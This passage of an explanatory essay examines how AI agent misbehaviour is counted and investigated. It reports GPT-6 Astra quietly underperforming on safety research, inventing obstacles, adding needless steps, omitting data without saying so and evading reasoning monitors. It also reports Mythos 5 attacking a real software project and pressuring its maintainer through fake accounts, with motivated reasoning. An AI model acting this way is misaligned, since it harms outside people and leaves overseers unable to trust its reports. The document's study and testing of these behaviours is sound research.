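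In September 2026 Axios reported, from unnamed sources, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating "tens of thousands" of incidents, including attempts to break out of test environments and get around monitors. Common Dreams' *AI Giants Probe 'Tens of Thousands' of Security Incidents* relays that the incidents came from both internal testing and the real world, and that OpenAI expects its review to take months. According to Digital Trends' *AI giants are probing ‘tens of thousands’ of security incidents*, some were routine exercises in which a company's staff try to make a model misbehave. No breakdown is public, so outsiders cannot tell how many incidents involved an ordinary user who lost something or was misled.

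### What people say when researchers ask them

Surveys avoid one weakness of incident counts because they also reach people who never post and people to whom nothing happened. But the results depend heavily on the question. Someone may fear that AI will one day escape human control and still be content with the AI tools they use. Someone else may distrust a coding agent because it writes bad code, without ever wondering whether it is pursuing its own aims.

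Waytz and colleagues surveyed undergraduates about how much of a mind they saw in their computers. The results separate students who saw more of a mind from those who saw less, but they do not give the share who believed their computer had intentions. The students were also thinking of ordinary computers that took no actions on their behalf.

The people who worked with compromised agents and those in the DISARM study also answered questions about AI beforehand, and they generally did not seem to expect deception. However, they had volunteered for AI research, so their answers cannot be generalized to the public or to professional developers.

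*AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports on 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore who used AI chatbots every day. Between April and June 2025, the researchers, several of whom work at Google, collected diaries from the participants, interviewed them and observed them at home or at work. Even serious errors did little to change how participants used AI if they felt it had made them more capable.

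One participant, a business owner whom the paper calls Rhonda, asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. It agreed and told her several times the work was nearly finished. Ten hours before the meeting it failed, and she had to make the presentation herself. She was exasperated but kept using it because she felt it had helped her with much more important things, including leaving a religious cult.

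False reports of progress like these are close to the most common kind of deception in the CLTR study, which includes a chatbot that invented ticket numbers and review queues for months. If Rhonda had posted a screenshot and called the chatbot a liar, the study might well have counted her case, but she treated it as an unreliable helper. The number of recorded incidents therefore depends partly on how users interpret what happens to them, which is what the count is supposed to reveal.

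Another participant, a medical student, laughed off a chatbot's invented investment figure. "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place," he said. A survey would record low trust and heavy use for someone with this attitude, but the low trust would not be evidence that a tool had ever worked against him.

The same study shows why researchers need to separate fears about the future from experience with a present tool. Most participants were very sceptical about AI's effect on society, worrying about isolation, lost jobs and even human extinction, and many also feared becoming dependent on it themselves. These concerns did not change how they planned to use their chatbots. However, Beacock and colleagues selected people who used AI daily, so the study missed anyone who had given up after a bad experience. A study of 51 people also cannot give reliable rates, and it concerned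 chatbots, which have less scope than agents to do things nobody requested.

A survey of the experience itself would have to ask about a specific recent event, such as whether an AI tool had done something in the past month that the person had told it not to do. It could then ask what the person thought the cause was and roughly how many jobs they had given the tool. Even a well-designed survey would not count incidents that respondents had not noticed.

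### The missing denominators

A rate needs a total to divide by, and for most of the rates that would matter to a user, nobody has published one.

| Unknown rate | What researchers have | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents per job given to an agent | 338 incidents reported on X in 30 days | The number of jobs agents did in that time, and the incidents nobody posted |
| Share of users who have had an agent defy them | Separate incidents, mostly from developers | Answers from a representative sample of users |
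| Share of suspicions that are right | 895 posts with fairly good evidence | A sample of suspicions, posted or not, with a verdict on each |
| Share of real interference that users notice | Results from staged attacks | The number of real cases, including those nobody noticed |
| Share of incidents that reflect an own aim | Scores for how suspicious each one looks | The cause of each incident in a representative sample |

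The first rate depends heavily on the number of jobs given to agents, which is missing. If the people who might have posted on X gave agents 10 million jobs in those 30 days, the 338 reports would amount to about one for every 30,000 jobs. If they gave agents a billion jobs, it would be about one for every 3 million. Both totals are invented, and we can't tell from the public evidence which is closer. If only one incident in a hundred reaches X, the incident rate would be a hundred times higher in either case.

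AI companies could supply much of the missing data, because they can count the jobs run on their own systems and monitor what their agents do. The observatory has called on the companies to monitor and disclose serious incidents, according to The News International. To calculate a rate, outsiders would also need the companies to disclose how many jobs their agents had done without a serious incident.

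## Investigations into whether an AI acted deliberately

Incident counts cannot show why any one incident happened. In 2026, AI companies and the UK AI Security Institute investigated the causes of a few incidents using complete logs, access to the model itself and enough computing power to run the same job hundreds of times, all of which ordinary users lack. They compared matched jobs, replayed events with one fact changed, and read what the models wrote as they worked.

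### Poor work on safety research

On 20 August 2026, OpenAI researchers noticed that their GPT-6 Astra model behaved strangely when working on AI safety. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* reports that the model added unnecessary preliminary steps, abandoned solutions that worked and claimed obstacles that did not exist. One researcher was using Astra to study sabotage by AI models. The project made no progress for days, then advanced quickly when the researcher switched to another model.

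At least one user outside OpenAI voiced a suspicion before the company published anything. In September Keltan, who works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), complained that Astra seemed to put subtle mistakes into MIRI's material on purpose. The blogger thezvi quotes Keltan's account in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. Keltan said that videos about the risk of human extinction from AI could take hours of revisions, whereas Keltan and Astra had made about 20 usable videos for a youth arts project within an hour.

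This was a sensible comparison, but the videos differed in more than their subject. A clip for a students' show may be easier to get right than an argument about extinction. Keltan also admitted having negative feelings about OpenAI, which could lead anyone to look harder for faults.

### The same code under two descriptions

OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) describes a test that removed such differences. Researchers changed only the names of variables and functions, the comments and the documentation in otherwise identical code, so that one version of each job read as safety research and the other as research on making AI more capable. They scored the results against a list of items the model could not see. Astra completed about 10 percent of the items in the safety version and about 16 percent in the other. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol showed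 essentially no gap, which suggests that the safety wording had not simply made the jobs harder to follow.

Only the wording differed, so it caused the gap, but the test does not show which aspect of the wording mattered. Safety researchers often build systems that look dangerous, such as models that evade monitors, and Astra may have reacted to the apparent danger rather than to the purpose of the work. A third version of each job, with equally alarming vocabulary but no connection to safety research, would help distinguish these explanations.

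OpenAI then removed some of the sessions, step by step, to see what the gap depended on.

| Sessions in the comparison | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All sessions | 6 |
| Leaving out open refusals | 5 |
| Also leaving out sessions in which the model's reasoning stated a decision to withhold help | 4.7 |
| Also leaving out sessions in which the reasoning expressed even brief ethical doubt | 0.75 |

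Open refusals and stated decisions to hold back account for little of the gap. Most of it disappears when sessions with ethical doubt are left out, but this doesn't prove that the doubt caused the poor work. Doubts probably arose most often in the most sensitive jobs, and Astra may have done worse on those jobs for some other reason.

OpenAI found the same behaviour in its employees' everyday use of Astra. In 0.25 percent of safety requests, the model's reasoning contained a decision to withhold help without telling the user, compared with 0.11 percent of requests about capabilities. IT之家 reports that in one case, a researcher asked for a data export that included a grading model's reasoning. Astra left the reasoning out and decided not to mention this in its summary. At the 0.25 percent rate, someone making ten safety requests a day would encounter such a decision about once every 40 days,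 and the finished work might look normal. The true rate of underperformance could be much higher, because most of the sessions that first worried OpenAI's researchers contained no obvious decision to underperform. The company's automatic monitors did not flag them as misalignment.

### An effect without a known cause

OpenAI did not find the exact cause. The gap was almost zero early in Astra's reinforcement learning and grew to 6 points as training continued. In certain tests, one of the graders from that training gave quietly reduced help a higher score than either an open refusal or a complete job, which could teach a model this habit. OpenAI could not establish that the grader was responsible. It also found a set of training examples that made the model more likely to invent limits on its permissions and to stop work on safety grounds. When researchers subtracted the effect of those examples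 from the finished model, the gap disappeared. But such subtraction is not a normal part of training and may change other things too. Further experiments did not show that the examples alone could explain the behaviour.

OpenAI considers excessive caution the simplest explanation. Instructions to be careful widened the gap by half, which is consistent with this. The company also searched many reasoning records for signs that Astra was hiding its abilities, trying to influence decisions about its release, or obstructing safety research as a strategy. It found none, though it could not rule out motives that did not appear in the records.

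Commentators disagreed about how much this matters. In the exchange that thezvi reproduces, an OpenAI employee who posts as roon said the model seemed uncomfortable with tasks such as training other models to misbehave, and that its motive did not look "all that malicious". The safety researcher Neel Nanda replied that an aligned model would simply tell the user it did not want to help. They could both be right, because roon was talking about the motive and Nanda about the concealment. Of the five explanations for overreach, a trained habit seems to fit best, but here the habit includes hiding what the model has left undone.

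Open refusals are easier to deal with than quiet underperformance, because a researcher whose model refuses can quickly rephrase the request or use another model. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested four earlier models for sabotage of safety research and found no confirmed case, although two of the models often refused the work openly. If developers train models to refuse less without removing the reluctance behind the refusals, some of that reluctance may turn into quiet underperformance. The grader that favoured reduced help shows one way this could happen, though nobody has yet shown that it did.

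### Why one user could not have seen it

Astra failed to complete about 84 percent of the items even when the jobs did not mention safety, so an unfinished item was only 0.90/0.84, or 1.07, times as likely under the safety wording. By the rule for updating odds, a user would need about ten unfinished items in a row to double the odds that Astra was treating their work differently. Invented obstacles are much easier to notice than unfinished items, but a user who caught one would still not know that the word "safety" had anything to do with it.

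To detect the gap by counting, a user would have to run many jobs under both descriptions. A standard formula gives the number of items needed in each version:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two completion rates. The 1.96 allows at most a 5 percent chance of declaring a gap when none exists, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real gap (80 percent power). With rates of 10 and 16 percent, the result is 7.84 × 0.2244 ÷ 0.0036, or about 490 items in each version.

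With 20 items in each version, the safety version would do as well as the other or better about 37 percent of the time by chance. Even 490 items in each version would be too few, because the formula treats items as independent, and items within one job tend to succeed or fail together. If each job had ten items and results within a job had a correlation of 0.3, the user would need about 3.7 times as many items, or roughly 180 jobs in each version.

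A large gap can show up in a small number of runs. Suppose an agent fails in 12 of 20 runs when a job mentions a certain topic and in 4 of 20 runs when it does not. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.02, meaning that a split at least this uneven would occur in about 2 experiments in 100 if the topic made no difference. A patient user could do these 40 runs in a few evenings if the job were short.

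The result would be weaker evidence if the user had tried several topics and reported only the one that seemed to make a difference. If a user tests ten topics that make no difference, with a 5 percent threshold for each, the chance of at least one false discovery could be as high as 40 percent. Anyone who suspects a topic because of earlier failures should test it on new runs and leave those failures out of the count.

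### Replaying an event with one fact changed

Comparing matched jobs can show that an agent treats one kind of work differently. For a single event, investigators can instead return to a point in the log, change something the model knew, and let it continue.

The UK AI Security Institute used this method on an incident of its own. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was supposed to retrieve information from a simulated network. Instead, it targeted a real software project, submitting harmful code and creating fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. In its reasoning, the model called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it had really mistaken them for characters, correcting the mistake should have stopped it.

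Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested this by editing the summary of earlier work that the model received just before it submitted the code. They added up to 16 statements suggesting or stating outright that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. In some runs they let the model continue with a simulator in place of the internet, and in others they asked it about the maintainer. They ran the job 25 times at each of nine levels, from no added statements to all 16.

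After about four added statements, the model usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the limits of the test. But it kept attacking in all 25 runs, even with all 16 statements. The researchers then added a section to the summary that said not to attack, and the model still kept attacking in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 3 to 31 percent. The instruction not to attack was much more effective than the facts, which is hard to explain if the only problem was a factual mistake.

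The gap between models' answers and their actions has some weaknesses as evidence. It depends on the question asked. In one comparison, six of the seven models often attacked despite saying, when asked, that this would harm a real person, but only three showed a clear gap when the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real. The answers and actions also came mostly from separate runs, so a model usually had not admitted the harm in the same run before attacking. The researchers counted a model as "carrying on" if it prepared an attack, even if it did not complete one.

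Replays also show whether an event was a fluke. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the incident from a chosen point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of runs, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models. A user who saw only the original event could not have known whether the model would attack in 83 percent of runs or 1 percent.

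Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 invented scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, while the other six did so in 8 percent or fewer. GPT-5.5 never did, but it mostly cited practical difficulty as its reason for stopping, whereas Claude Opus 5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. An agent's clean record may therefore reflect a lack of opportunity. It may also reflect good behaviour under observation, because the newer Anthropic models, which attacked least, were much more likely to recognise that the scenarios were tests of their conduct. Astra usually stated that the results it was receiving were fabricated, so its 32 percent rate may not hold in real settings.

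### Reading what the model believed

Models such as Mythos 5 write out reasoning before they act, and investigators can read it, whereas the explanations users demand from a model come afterwards. Anthropic relied on this reasoning in July 2026, when it disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected. Because the models kept referring to a simulation in their reasoning, Anthropic said they appeared to have believed that the real targets they attacked were part of the exercise.

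In September, Anthropic withdrew that conclusion and said it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Its second investigation focused on an incident, separate from the UK institute's, in which Mythos 5 published harmful code that real computers then installed. Researchers showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence separately, and the copies rated 79 percent of it as likely to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly described the evidence as real only about 1 percent of the time.

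Some of this contrast is reasonable. The instructions had ruled out internet access, and anyone who is fairly sure they are in a simulation will take a realistic detail as a sign that the simulation is good. But that confidence should weaken when four-fifths of the evidence looks real, and the model's answers moved in the opposite direction. Researchers paused the log at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it settled on its plan, it acknowledged the possibility in about 88 percent of answers. By action 250 of nearly 1,900, this had fallen to about 15 percent.

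The model's answers also depended on who it was told would read them. When researchers described the question as a private note that no operator would read, the model acknowledged possible harm 27 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent otherwise. When it admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56 percent of cases and stopped or reduced what it was doing in only 7 percent.

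Järviniemi and colleagues found a similar slant in their incident. They listed 15 bad arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. The most common was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers keep such files. All the clearly bad arguments they saw supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and so that the model could continue. Random mistakes would presumably have supported both conclusions. They call the pattern "motivated reasoning" and think the likely motive was finishing the task.

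Anthropic also edited the log of its own incident. Signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 much more likely to say that it might be, but did not significantly change what the model did. An unambiguous statement that the model had reached a live computer on the public internet stopped it from publishing the code by its original route in every replay. The UK institute found that even plain statements failed, and the position of the information may explain the difference. Anthropic's statement was in the latest output, whereas the UK institute's were in a summary of past work. When Anthropic put a reminder of the task's limits immediately before the model's next step, the model stopped in 90 percent of replays. When three of the model's own steps came in between, it stopped in 40 percent.

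Researchers used the same methods on Claude Opus 4.7, which attacked a real company in another incident, and reached a different diagnosis. In its reasoning, the model acknowledged that the company was real but assumed it was a permitted target because it shared a name with the fictional company in the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. It had been careless about a fact that mattered to its decision, whereas the facts seem to have had little effect on what Mythos 5 did. Anthropic found no sign in these incidents of a goal beyond the assigned task or of attempts to evade oversight. On this evidence, Mythos 5 was recklessly pursuing somebody else's aim rather than its own.

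A model's written reasoning may become less useful as evidence. One of Anthropic's new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the monitor accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. OpenAI acknowledges that Astra could evade monitors that read its reasoning, though mostly in tests where it was told to try. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the system card for Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reports that the newer model is even better at evading monitors in some tests and more often omits known obstacles from its reports.

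### Researchers can see too much as well

Investigators can see intentions that are not there, even when they have a log to examine. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Researchers who had raised the animals like children collected impressive anecdotes, such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded and counted everything that his own chimpanzee, Nim, signed. He found that Nim's longest "sentence" was a jumbled request for an orange, and that trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it.

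Summerfield and colleagues, who worked at the UK AI Security Institute, criticise scheming research for relying on anecdotes, often lacking control conditions, having no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describing results in language that presupposes beliefs and desires. One study of cheating at chess counted unexpected moves as possible attempts to confuse the opponent, although a model may just have played badly. In other studies, researchers gave a model two conflicting goals and a sinister story, then reported that it sometimes followed the wrong goal. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a model with conflicting instructions about which dessert to recommend would waver in the same way without alarming anyone.

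They also answer objections they expected. One is that a single case is enough to reveal a worst-case danger. They reply that when a tennis player calls a good serve out, only repetition shows whether the player cheats or misjudged one ball. Another objection is that models openly describe their schemes in their reasoning. They reply that written reasoning may only partly reflect what produces the output. Anthropic's retraction a year later supports their caution. They concede that AI, unlike apes, changes quickly, and that waiting for every control condition could make a warning come too late.

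Another reply is that scheming would be so dangerous that researchers should accept weak evidence of it. Summerfield and colleagues object that the importance of a conclusion should not affect how likely people think it is. That is correct, but the stakes can still affect what people do. Someone who sees a 5 percent chance that an agent is working against them can take away its access to the company's database without raising that estimate.

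Later studies meet some of these criticisms. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), a project with the testing organisation Apollo Research, measured "covert actions", meaning the deliberate withholding or distortion of information relevant to the task. Further training reduced them from 13 percent to 0.4 percent in one model. These rates are better evidence than anecdotes, though calling the actions "deliberate" assumes part of what the critics wanted researchers to prove. The matched coding jobs of 2026 meet the criticisms more fully. They had a control condition and an earlier model for comparison, and OpenAI reported the gap without claiming that the model was plotting. "Motivated reasoning" is the kind of language Summerfield and colleagues warn about, but Järviniemi and colleagues tied the term to the direction of the bad arguments, which others can count.

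### What a user can borrow

The easiest method is to give the same job to another model, as OpenAI's researcher did when the sabotage project stalled. If the second model finishes it, the obstacle was probably not real. This does not show why the first model failed, because the second may be better at that kind of work.

Users can also run a small version of the matched test. They should:

1. Make two versions of a job that differ only in the feature they suspect, such as its stated purpose.
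2. Decide in advance what counts as a failure and how many runs to do. Twenty of each is enough for a gap as large as 20 percent against 60 percent, by the formula above.
3. Start every run in a new session, on copies of the files and without access to anything live.
4. Have somebody score the results without knowing which version produced them.

Step 3 matters for safety as well as accuracy, because an agent that deletes things it should not can also do so during a test. New sessions keep one run from influencing the next. They are also useful outside tests, because Mythos 5 judged evidence quite differently when it saw the evidence without the history of the task. If an agent reports that something is blocking its work, the user can paste the error message into a new session, without the agent's interpretation, and ask what the message means.

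A user who suspects that an agent misunderstood the situation can change one fact and repeat the job, as the investigators did. For example, if an agent has edited an off-limits file, the user could say in the next run that a colleague is working on that file. If the agent then leaves the file alone, it probably lacked that information, but if it still edits the file, more explanation is unlikely to help. Judging by the replays, it may also help to repeat an important limit just before a risky step instead of relying on an instruction given an hour earlier. Anthropic tested this on its own models in only a few incidents, but the reminder takes just one sentence to add.

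Many products show users only a summary of the model's reasoning or none of it, and no user can inspect the training. One person also cannot detect small gaps, but 25 colleagues who each scored 20 items in both versions would have 500 scores for each version, roughly enough to detect a gap like Astra's if the items were independent.
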